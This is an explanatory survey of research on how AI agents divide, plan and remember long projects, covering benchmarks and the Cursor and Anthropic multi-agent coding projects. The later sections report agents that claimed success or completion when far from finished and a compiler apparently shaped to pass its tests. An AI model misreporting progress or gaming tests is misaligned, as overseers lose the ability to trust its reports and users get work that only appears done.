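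| Words in the list | Divisions correct | Short lists solved correctly | Merges correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

The model divided the 90-word lists perfectly but got the whole task wrong about nine times in ten, because it had a small chance of error on each of the many short lists and merges. When the prompt contained examples of this task, the success rate on 90 words rose to 45%.

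The task was easy to divide, so the perfect scores for dividing it are not very impressive. A list of words can be cut anywhere without changing the answer, and an example in the prompt showed how to split a different word-list problem into shorter lists. The experiment shows that a system can fail even with a good division, but it provides little evidence about projects where good divisions are hard to find.

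Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also proved a condition for when dividing can pay off. Let *d* be the chance of dividing a problem correctly, *m* the chance of merging the answers correctly and *u* the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Under their assumptions, dividing can beat the direct attempt only if

*d* × *m* > *u*.

Perfect work on the pieces can't make up for a bad division or merge. If a model divides correctly 90% of the time and merges correctly 80% of the time, its success rate after dividing is at most 72%, so it should attempt the task directly if it has a 75% chance of succeeding. In the experiment, dividing only started to beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning somewhere between 10 and 20 words. From that point, dividing also used less computation than a method that made several attempts and picked the most consistent answer. On 90 words, it produced about a quarter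 as much text as that method.

For a one-hour system facing a year of work, *u* is practically zero, so the condition is easy to meet. A system that usually divides badly could still gain something by trying. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a useful success rate, because all the pieces also have to be right.

The formula also assumes that nobody repairs mistakes along the way. In a second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length, then reverse the list. It sometimes produced a subtask to reverse a list without including the list. The call that merged the answers could see the original problem, so it could recognise the mistake and solve the whole problem itself. This works for a list of up to 20 words, but whoever combines the parts of the billing system can't redo the year's work.

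Checking the finished product may help as much as dividing the task at the start. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested both on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and making a slide deck about it. Their system could divide a task into at most six subtasks, and it could compare the finished product with the original request and repair any faults it found.

| Version | Score | Minutes per task |
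|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 |
| Dividing only | 0.804 | 38 |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 30 |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 |

Checking raised the score as much as dividing did and took much less time, but the differences are small enough that luck may explain part of them. The checking-only version made repairs in 3.9% of cases. If that means four of the 104 tasks, the repairs could have raised the average by at most about 0.04, and only if each one turned a zero into a perfect score. To produce the reported gain of 0.033, they would have had to come close to that maximum.

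### Planning once, at every step or when needed

The simplest way to use a plan is to write it at the start and follow it to the end. At the other extreme, an agent can reason afresh before every action, as in the popular method ReAct. ADaPT, a method from 2023, falls in between. It divides a task further only when the executor fails at it, according to Erdogan and colleagues. Its planner doesn't have to predict which subtasks will be too hard, but somebody has to notice the failure. ADaPT would not have divided the water company's meter part further, because that part did exactly what its instructions required.

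*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares four approaches on trip planning, questions that require several searches, and simulated science experiments. The paper's own method, Task-Decoupled Planning, divides the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. If something goes wrong, it first revises only the plan for the current subtask. After finishing a batch of subtasks, it checks whether the overall division still makes sense. Each cell in the table gives the score out of 100 with DeepSeek-V3.2, then with GPT-4o.

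| Approach | Trip planning | Questions | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each action (ReAct) | 30 / 28 | 72 / 73 | 58 / 51 |
| One plan, never revised | 28 / 25 | 55 / 61 | 39 / 39 |
| Revising the whole plan | 25 / 26 | 57 / 48 | 45 / 50 |
| Revising one subtask's plan | 34 / 30 | 73 / 69 | 56 / 53 |

A fixed plan was never the best choice, as one would expect when agents learn as they go. But revising the whole plan often did little better than never revising it, and sometimes did worse. Reasoning before each action, without any overall plan, came close to the best score nearly everywhere, so these tasks may not require much planning.

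Trip planning should be the exception, since flights, hotels and meals all have to fit one budget. But every method did badly at it, and none produced more than three itineraries out of 120 that met every requirement. The scores don't show this because they are averages of six measures.

Revising less of the plan took much less computation. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning used about 1,700 output tokens per question, compared with roughly 9,900 for revising the whole plan. For the science experiments, the figures were about 5,100 and 19,800. Li and colleagues don't compare the computation used by the other two approaches.

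One of their examples shows when a local repair is enough. While planning a trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois, the system found no flight home from Peoria on the right day. It looked for another way to travel and left the search for hotels unchanged. That works if the new route costs about the same, but the traveller had a budget of $1,900, so a much more expensive journey home would have left less for hotels. Similarly, replanning the charges part alone couldn't have dealt with the price rise on the 15th.

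In *Plan-and-Act*, by contrast, revising the whole plan after every action raised the success rate from 44% to 54%, about 17 more tasks out of 165. For example, when the task is to follow the top contributor, the first plan can't include a name because the planner hasn't seen the list yet. Once the executor opens the list, the next plan can include the name and later plans can repeat it, so the plan also works as a memory. But Erdogan and colleagues also gave the planner extra training in replanning, so more frequent replanning doesn't explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues used the method without special training, which may be why it did so much worse in their tests.

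*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) varied when agents planned while keeping the model the same. The agents played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 70B | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 70B | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
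| Llama 8B, specially trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the benefit. In the receding-horizon loop that engineers use, the main drawback of frequent replanning is the extra computing time. But a language model may make a different plan each time and abandon half-finished work. Paglieri and colleagues found signs of this in a second test, where agents navigated a network they could only partly see. The agent that planned at every step doubled back the most.

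No single replanning interval was best. On the network, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with roughly one plan at the start, than with frequent planning. The untrained 8B model generally did worse the more it planned.

Prompting a model to plan only when necessary didn't work either, since models tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had to train the 8B model to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, a model that was allowed to plan scored 0.210, compared with 0.274 for one that wasn't. Knowing when to replan is therefore a separate skill, but a small model could learn it while seeing at most its last 16 observations. This gives some support to the brief-planner version of the argument, at least in a game where the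 current position contains most of the relevant information.

None of these agents finished the game by collecting a diamond on its own. The trained 8B model did so after about 20 attempts when a person wrote its plans. The person told it to look for iron, place a crafting table with a furnace nearby, make an iron pickaxe and then go to the diamond. The model could carry out each step but hadn't combined them by itself. A better planner therefore got more out of the same executor, although one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

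### Noticing that a plan has failed

An agent that replans only when needed has to recognise when it needs a new plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, without changing its plan.

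Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In 34 runs, the mistake happened while an agent was carrying out an action, and in 24 while it was planning, choosing an action or delegating. Half of the mistakes happened within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run ended, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

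The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the tracing. Wang and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents notice a problem and recover. Still, more frequent replanning would probably have prevented few of these failures, because the agents had the information they needed and didn't use it.

### Tens of steps and months of work

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the number of steps in a task from the time it takes a person. The tasks in these experiments have few steps. Cao and Liu allowed 50 turns, Li and colleagues allowed 30 to 60 steps, and *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of plans for web agents, allowed 30 actions. Most of the web tasks would probably take a person minutes. The everyday tasks in *OneDayAgent* are larger, but the system still had a two-hour limit.

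Yet an agent that replans after each of 50 steps makes about as many planning decisions as the water company's architects would make in a year if they planned every Friday. A more important difference is that the web agent can discover a bad decision sooner. If it clicks on the wrong link, it sees the wrong page straight away and can usually go back, whereas the missing meter readings did not come to light until the seventh month. The short tasks also leave little history to track, and the planner in *Plan-and-Act* had thousands of similar examples to learn from.

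Some of the results probably apply to longer projects anyway. A planner that doesn't understand the work can mislead a good executor whether the job takes minutes or months, and dividing a job into more pieces creates more chances for mistakes in combining them. The results on how often to replan are less likely to carry over. Replanning after every action helped web agents because they learned something new from nearly every action, but not every week in the billing project brings new information.

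None of these experiments tests whether a planner has to stay with a project from start to finish. A new experiment could give the same workers a project lasting several weeks, with an important requirement that only comes to light near the end. In one condition, a single planner would stay throughout, and in the other, a new planner would take over every day with only the written record. If the planners did equally well in both conditions, that would be strong evidence for the brief-planner version. If the daily replacements did much worse, the planner that stayed must have learned something that the record left out.

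## Tests of how much of a long project an AI model can keep in view

An AI planner that stays with a project for weeks depends on written records almost as much as a newcomer does. A person who works on the billing system for months learns how its parts fit together, but a language model normally learns nothing permanent while it works. It has what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is all it can take in at one time. It can have a global view of the project only if the relevant facts are in that window or in a record it can search.

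Developers measure a model's context window in tokens, and four tokens make about three English words. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million in February 2024, and xAI's Grok 4.20 reached two million in February 2026. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or fifteen novels.

Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the length of the context window with the length of the task. A system with a short window can get through a long task if it keeps summarising its work. If every session starts blank, even a huge window carries nothing over from the day before. A model also doesn't necessarily make good use of everything that fits into its window.

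### From planted facts to chains of links

In the simplest test, researchers hide one sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that the models of the time did best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input, and much worse when it was in the middle. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, reports that leading models can now reliably find a single planted fact among more than a million tokens.

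The question usually repeats some of the words in the planted sentence, which makes the sentence easier to find. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed that clue. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. Models that did well on short texts did much worse on texts of 32,000 tokens. The billing project's documents would be difficult in the same way, because a rule that prices can change on any date shares almost no words with an instruction to pass on one total per month.

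Other tests require the model to use more than one fact. MRCR places eight very similar items in a long conversation, and the model has to find a particular one, such as the third. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between randomly named points. The model has to list either every point that links directly to a given one or every point a certain number of links away. In OOLONG, the model needs almost every line because it has to sort hundreds of entries into types and then answer a question about the totals.

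### Scores at up to a million tokens

Some current models make few mistakes on MRCR at 128,000 tokens, or about 100,000 words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives scores of 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. None of the three is its developer's strongest model.

Scores still fall at greater lengths. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives these GraphWalks results, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missing points and wrong ones:

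| Model | Direct links, 256,000 tokens | Direct links, 1 million | Several links away, 256,000 tokens | Several links away, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

As the input grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Mythos 5's score fell by less than three points when it only had to find direct links, but by about twelve when it had to follow a chain of links. The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI, and Anthropic adjusted the scoring and the prompt for its own models, so comparisons between the two companies' models are rough.

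In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. They calculated each model's overall score twice, first averaging over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and then over lengths up to a million. The second score was lower by 24% on average, by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7. They cut the middle out of inputs that didn't fit a model's context window, so some of the steepest drops come from text the model never received. But one of the three parts of the overall score uses inputs of fixed length and can't drop, which makes the decline look smaller.

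The decline also depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.2's average for finding planted items fell from 88 to 47, while its average for learning from examples in the prompt stayed near 98. Scores on questions about large programs fell relatively little for many models. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on nearby code. If so, the small drop is less encouraging for planning that requires connecting distant parts of a project.

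A long input can be difficult for reasons besides its length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on simple versions of tasks about 128,000 tokens long, but every model's performance collapsed on harder versions. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens in most of these tests, which may explain part of the collapse. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems, but a small OpenAI model's error rate changed by at most four percentage points. A project's history is harder to ignore than irrelevant prose, because some of it matters and some is out of date.

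Long inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. When asked about things the documents never mentioned, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, invented answers 42% of the time at the shorter length and 54% at the longer one. A planner with this weakness might look for a rule about when prices can change and invent one if the documents don't contain it.

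### Conflicts that nobody asks about

In all these tests, somebody asks a question and the model looks for the answer. Suppose the billing project's documents contain 500,000 words, with the rule about price changes near the beginning and the instruction to pass on monthly totals near the end. A good model could probably find either passage on request. If somebody asked whether a price rise on the 15th would cause trouble, the model might well find both and see the conflict. But nobody asks this in the first month, so the planner has to think of the question, even though nothing in either passage points to the other.

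A model that is good at finding facts isn't necessarily good at understanding a large project. Across the 26 models Huang and colleagues tested, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, scores for finding planted items barely correlated (0.07) with scores for understanding and repairing large programs. GPT-5.2 scored 88 for finding items and 41 for code, while Kimi K2.6 scored 36 and 66.

Zhang and colleagues' test, OOLONG-Pairs, comes closer to measuring what a planner needs. The model has to list the pairs of entries that together meet some condition, so it has to consider nearly every possible pair. A list of *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on inputs of 32,000 tokens, compared with 44 on ordinary OOLONG with inputs four times as long.

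The model may have scored low partly because the list of pairs can be longer than it can produce in one answer. In another way the test is easier than planning, because the question specifies which pairs count, while a planner looking for conflicts doesn't know in advance what they will look like.

### A million lines of code and their summary

A planner could avoid reading everything by working from a plan and a list of interfaces, which records what each part needs from the others and what it delivers. To estimate how much this saves, suppose a program has a million lines of ten tokens each, divided into 20,000 50-line functions. Suppose also that other parts of the program use one function in ten, that each of those 2,000 functions gets a 50-token entry in the list, and that the plan is 20 pages long.

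| Material | Tokens | Equivalent in English words |
|---|---|---|
| All the code | 10,000,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Interface list | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Plan | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The code would fill a million-token window ten times over. The list and the plan together are about one ninetieth as long and would fit into a 128,000-token window, a length at which the best models still find things reliably. The estimate depends most on how many functions need an entry. If all 20,000 needed one, the list alone would fill the million-token window.

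The saving is even larger for a planner that compares parts two at a time. Comparing every pair of functions would mean reading about 200 billion tokens, while comparing every pair of list entries would take about 200 million. A company could divide those 200 million tokens among thousands of short model calls.

However, each entry leaves out nearly everything about how its function works. The meter part's entry might be "returns the water a customer used in a given month". This is accurate, and it contains everything the charges part needed for the first six months. It doesn't mention that the meter part deletes the daily readings, because an interface list describes only what a part delivers. An architect could compare all two million pairs of entries without discovering the deletion.

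### Summaries, files and recursive calls

Many AI agents use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary when the context window is nearly full. Anthropic used it when testing Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The system compacted the context at 200,000 tokens, and the model could use up to ten million tokens in total. Mythos 5 answered 88% of the questions. Compaction suits this kind of search because the agent can discard a page after finding that it doesn't contain the answer. Anthropic left compaction off for a benchmark of long research reports because it didn't help significantly.

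Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details "can safely be forgotten". Their alternative, the Recursive Language Model, keeps the whole input outside the model's context window, as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes short programs that search the input, split it and pass pieces to further model calls, each with its own window. The programs store the results in other variables, and the model receives only the start of anything they print, so its own window fills slowly however long the input is.

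They compared this method with several others, using GPT-5 as the main model. The scores are out of 100:

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Input in a file, with a coding agent | 64 | 94 | 52 | 5 |
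| Recursive method without further model calls | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| Recursive method with one level of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive method with three levels of calls | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5's zero on document research only means that the input didn't fit in its 272,000-token window. Putting the input in a file worked slightly better than one level of recursive calls on the first two tasks. Both tasks depend on a few relevant files or documents, so an agent that can search doesn't have to read the rest. The recursive method had a large advantage only on OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly all of the input matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.1. With the input in a file, it scored 84 on document research but only 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs.

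The table is somewhat unfair to compaction because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries. When they repeated the tests with Qwen3-Coder, one level of recursive calls beat compaction by only four to seven points on the first three tasks, but by 23 points on OOLONG-Pairs. The 32,000-token inputs in that test fit easily into either model's window, so compaction was probably never triggered.

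The recursive method also requires the model to divide the work itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often recovered from a bad first division, but the first attempt still affected the result. Examples of good divisions in the prompt helped, even when they came from an unrelated task. Extra levels of calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs but made Qwen3-Coder worse at the code questions, because its programs often contained errors and each level added more.

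In another test, GPT-5.2 had to solve long problems made up of subproblems that depend on one another. Each cell gives the percentage it solved:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With the recursive method | With the recursive method and hints on how to divide the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Computer science | 40 | 11 | 46 |
| Chemistry | 37 | 50 | 52 |
| Logic | 54 | 87 | 99 |
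| Chess | 37 | 93 | 99 |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive method did much worse than the model alone until people supplied hints, and then it did better. The executor and the tools stayed the same, so the difference came from knowing how to divide the problem. This supports the planner argument's claim that division takes skill, although in this case people could write the skill into a prompt.

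Large programming tasks combine these methods, because the code that an agent has already written is an outside record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 tests long context only with ProgramBench. The agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs that used up to a million tokens of context. This shows that a model can keep a substantial program consistent while writing it. But the agent can run the original, which never changes, whenever it is unsure what its own version should do, while the water company has no finished billing system to copy.

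### What the record leaves out

A planner evidently doesn't need to fit a whole project in its context window to answer questions about it. GPT-5 answered 91% of the research questions correctly using documents totalling more than twenty times the length of its window. This favours the version of the argument in which each planner works only briefly, because a new planner could consult the same record at any point in the project.

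The method depends on keeping the original record. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), which studies a related design, describes every way of shortening a context as a function Π that turns the full text *x* into the text given to the model. Because Π(Π(*x*)) = Π(*x*), looking at the shortened text again reveals nothing new. In that design, a call that works on a subproblem passes only its answer back to the call above. If a call returned monthly totals after reasoning about whether to keep the daily readings, the planner above it would receive the totals without that reasoning.

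Whoever writes a summary has to guess what later work will need, as the designer of the meter part did. An agent's notes to itself have the same weakness, even if it stores them in files. Keeping the full documents alongside the summary removes most of the risk, and storing text costs very little.

Even with a complete record, the planner has to know where to look. It could have short model calls compare every pair of the 2,000 entries in the interface list, but if they wrongly reported a conflict in one of every 1,000 pairs, it would have to sort through about 2,000 false alarms. Some conflicts also appear only when three parts are combined, and 2,000 entries form 1.3 billion groups of three. A planner that knows the project well can skip most of these comparisons, much as the lidar designer could tell within a second what a weaker laser would affect.

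A list of dependencies can take over part of that job, like the shared graph of theorems that AI agents used when formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helps only with the dependencies it contains. Suppose prices sometimes rise in the middle of a month, but the old bills don't show it and only a clerk in the billing office knows. A larger context window won't help. The planner can find out only by asking the clerk, whom a planner is more likely to have met after months at the company, or by running the system until a bill comes out wrong.

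## Software built by large teams of AI agents

Between November 2025 and July 2026, two companies had teams of AI agents write programs far too large for one agent's context window. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had its agents write a web browser and a database. Anthropic had its agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The companies often changed several things at once, so these projects are harder to interpret than controlled experiments. But the work was much larger than in such experiments, and the agents did it both with and without a planner.

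### Reorganising the browser team

Wilson Lin ran the browser project and described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026, then in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases* a month later. Lin kept the same goal but changed how the agents divided the work, so the project is a rough natural experiment on planning.

At first a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a plan for the browser, and Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when it was far from finished.

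Lin later tried a team of equals. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. Lin then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

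In the next version, a planner set out the approach for each round of work, and a lead agent handed out tasks to executors, which Lin calls workers. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and an agent that went in a bad direction often couldn't change course until the next round.

To make the plan more flexible, Lin merged the planner with the lead agent. The combined agent had to plan, do research, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It started to pause at random, do the work itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks, and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many jobs at once.

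In the final version, a root planner was responsible for the whole browser but wrote no code. It could hand part of the project to a subplanner, which could divide that part again. Each worker saw only its own task. When it finished, it sent a report, including any concerns and unexpected findings, to the planner that had requested the work. This system ran for a week without intervention and made as many as 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

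The sequence suggests that a large project benefits from agents that only plan, but that no single agent has to do all the planning, because the root planner could leave most decisions to subplanners. In January, Lin wrote that the system still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". This is some evidence for the brief-planner version of the argument, because on the long-planner version a planner should gain from staying with the project for a long time.

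This isn't strong evidence, because Lin gives few measurements and the team also switched from Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and kept rewriting the instructions. Lin found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding, but published no figures for the comparison.

### What the browser was like

When Willison (2026) interviewed Lin for *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the browser could load pages from Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. One of the agents had turned off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents were still working on the browser's support for it. Cursor never intended people to use the browser.

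An outside assessment raises doubts about how well the planners divided the work. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. The architecture scored 2.1, partly because the components depended heavily on one another. The firm, which sells code-analysis software, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a system that scored 4.

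Yet Lin told Willison that most commits didn't conflict, because the planners gave the workers tasks that rarely overlapped. A planner can evidently keep workers from editing the same files without making the parts of the program independent. Conflicting edits show up immediately, but parts that depend too much on each other cause trouble mainly when someone wants to change the program later.

One early design choice did cause trouble later, because the first simple version of the browser, without JavaScript, had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blamed the original instructions. In a later run with better instructions, the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. The split left the code badly broken, but they had it working again within a few days. If a team can rebuild a program that quickly, foresight matters less, except for steps that rewriting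 the code can't undo, such as deleting the daily readings.

The agents didn't need flawless execution either. When Lin required every commit to be correct, one small error could stop the whole system because many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. When Lin allowed some errors, other agents soon repaired them, so the number of errors stayed low and steady. MAKER needed a million moves without a mistake because its design included no step for going back to fix a wrong one.

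### The same models with better rules

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a second project, in which agents had to write their own version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original program, its source code, its tests or the internet. Lin graded their versions on millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents didn't know about this test.

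Lin compared the old and new versions of Cursor's harness, the software that starts the agents, gives them instructions and passes their work along. Both versions ran the same models for the same length of time. After four hours, the new runs answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. All the new runs later reached 100%.

In the old system, two planners unaware of each other often designed the same thing in different ways. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system split the program into 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database query language. The new system settled on nine packages early and never added another. The old system's run also produced over 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents' changes to the same code clashed, before Lin paused it at just under two hours. The new system's run had fewer than 1,000 in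 four hours.

Dividing the planning had therefore created a new problem of fitting the planners' decisions together. Lin dealt with it mainly through rules and shared records:

- Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the project they handed out would settle the same question.
- Agents wrote their decisions in shared design documents. Any code that relied on a decision contained a link to its document, and the compiler checked the link. If two planners contradicted each other, another agent merged their documents, and the links led to the code that had to change.
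- An agent could deliberately break shared code if it left a comment explaining why. Everything that depended on the old design then failed to compile, so the agents responsible found the comment and updated their own parts.

Workers had also been bad at resolving merge conflicts. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolved conflicts for them. In the browser project, Lin had removed an agent with a similar job because all the work had to pass through it, and had thought workers could handle conflicts themselves.

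With these changes, the documents and the compiler's checks held much of the global view, and no planner had to remember it all. Lin compares the agents' shared notes to stigmergy, in which insects coordinate through traces they leave in their environment. In the billing project, a link from the charges part to the decision about monthly totals would have shown which code to change after the price rise on the 15th. But it wouldn't have revealed the problem sooner, because nobody had written down a decision that contradicted the monthly totals.

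The new rules also reduced the amount of code. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed the whole test, but the old system's database engine had 64,305 lines and the new system's had 9,908. Lin doesn't explain exactly what counts as engine code. Still, the difference is a reason to distrust estimates of a project's size based on the amount of code, such as Software Improvement Group's figure of 110 person-years for the browser, part of which may reflect duplicated work.

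The models were the same, so the improvement came from the harness. People had designed it after watching earlier teams of agents fail, much as Ought's staff took over designing strategies for its participants.

### What the planner cost

Lin used four combinations of models for the graded runs. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* also reports the cost of two more runs, which Lin graded only informally. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own, cheaper model.

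| Planner | Workers | Total cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | No formal grade |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | No formal grade |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 and planning with Opus 4.8 cost about $930. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers cost $9,373 and planning cost about $1,190. The workers account for about 97% of the difference in total cost between the two runs.

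Lin concludes that a large task needs a leading model at only a few moments, mainly for the original division and the important design decisions. Once the planner has written explicit instructions, cheaper models only have to follow them. This is close to the brief-planner version of the argument, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because no run paired a weak planner with strong workers or had Composer plan for itself. If Composer had also reached 100% as the planner, the project wouldn't have needed a leading model. Lin hopes to test every combination in future.

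The workers ran on Composer 2.5, which, according to The Decoder, performs about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, the planner in another run. The results therefore don't show that agents with a short task horizon could have built the database.

The planner was the only model that changed between the two runs with Composer workers. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it wrote so much less that its planning bill was slightly lower. Fable's workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, which made the whole run about two-thirds more expensive. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out. With only one reported run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

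### A compiler without a lead agent

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a very different experience with a team of equals. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C, with no lead agent assigning the work. Carlini instructed each agent to break the problem into small pieces and decide what to do next. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another.

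Whenever an agent finished a session, a new one started with only the code and written notes. There were nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so even if all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours. The team produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a widely used compiler.

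This is some of the best evidence for the no-planner version. No agent stayed with the project for long, and none was in charge of it. Instead, they had a large supply of tests. Each failing test was a separate task with quick, reliable feedback, so the agents could usually pick what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini solved this by writing a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files in that selection. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed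 together although each file worked separately, and finding those pairs required another method.

Carlini did the planning himself when the work was hardest to divide. He also gave some agents permanent roles, such as merging duplicated code or criticising the design.

A single agent may have made the most important division of the compiler. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, found in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which he describes as a competent textbook design with nothing novel in it. Compiler designers have divided compilers into much the same parts for decades, so an agent could do this well in one session without having worked on the project before. This fits the brief-planner version, at least for familiar kinds of program.

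In the later stages, new features frequently broke old ones, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks. He tried hard to fix several remaining weaknesses but didn't fully succeed. Even at its best, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all its optimisations turned off. Lattner also saw signs that the agents had designed parts of the compiler to pass the tests and that it wouldn't handle other programs well.

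### When equal agents can coordinate

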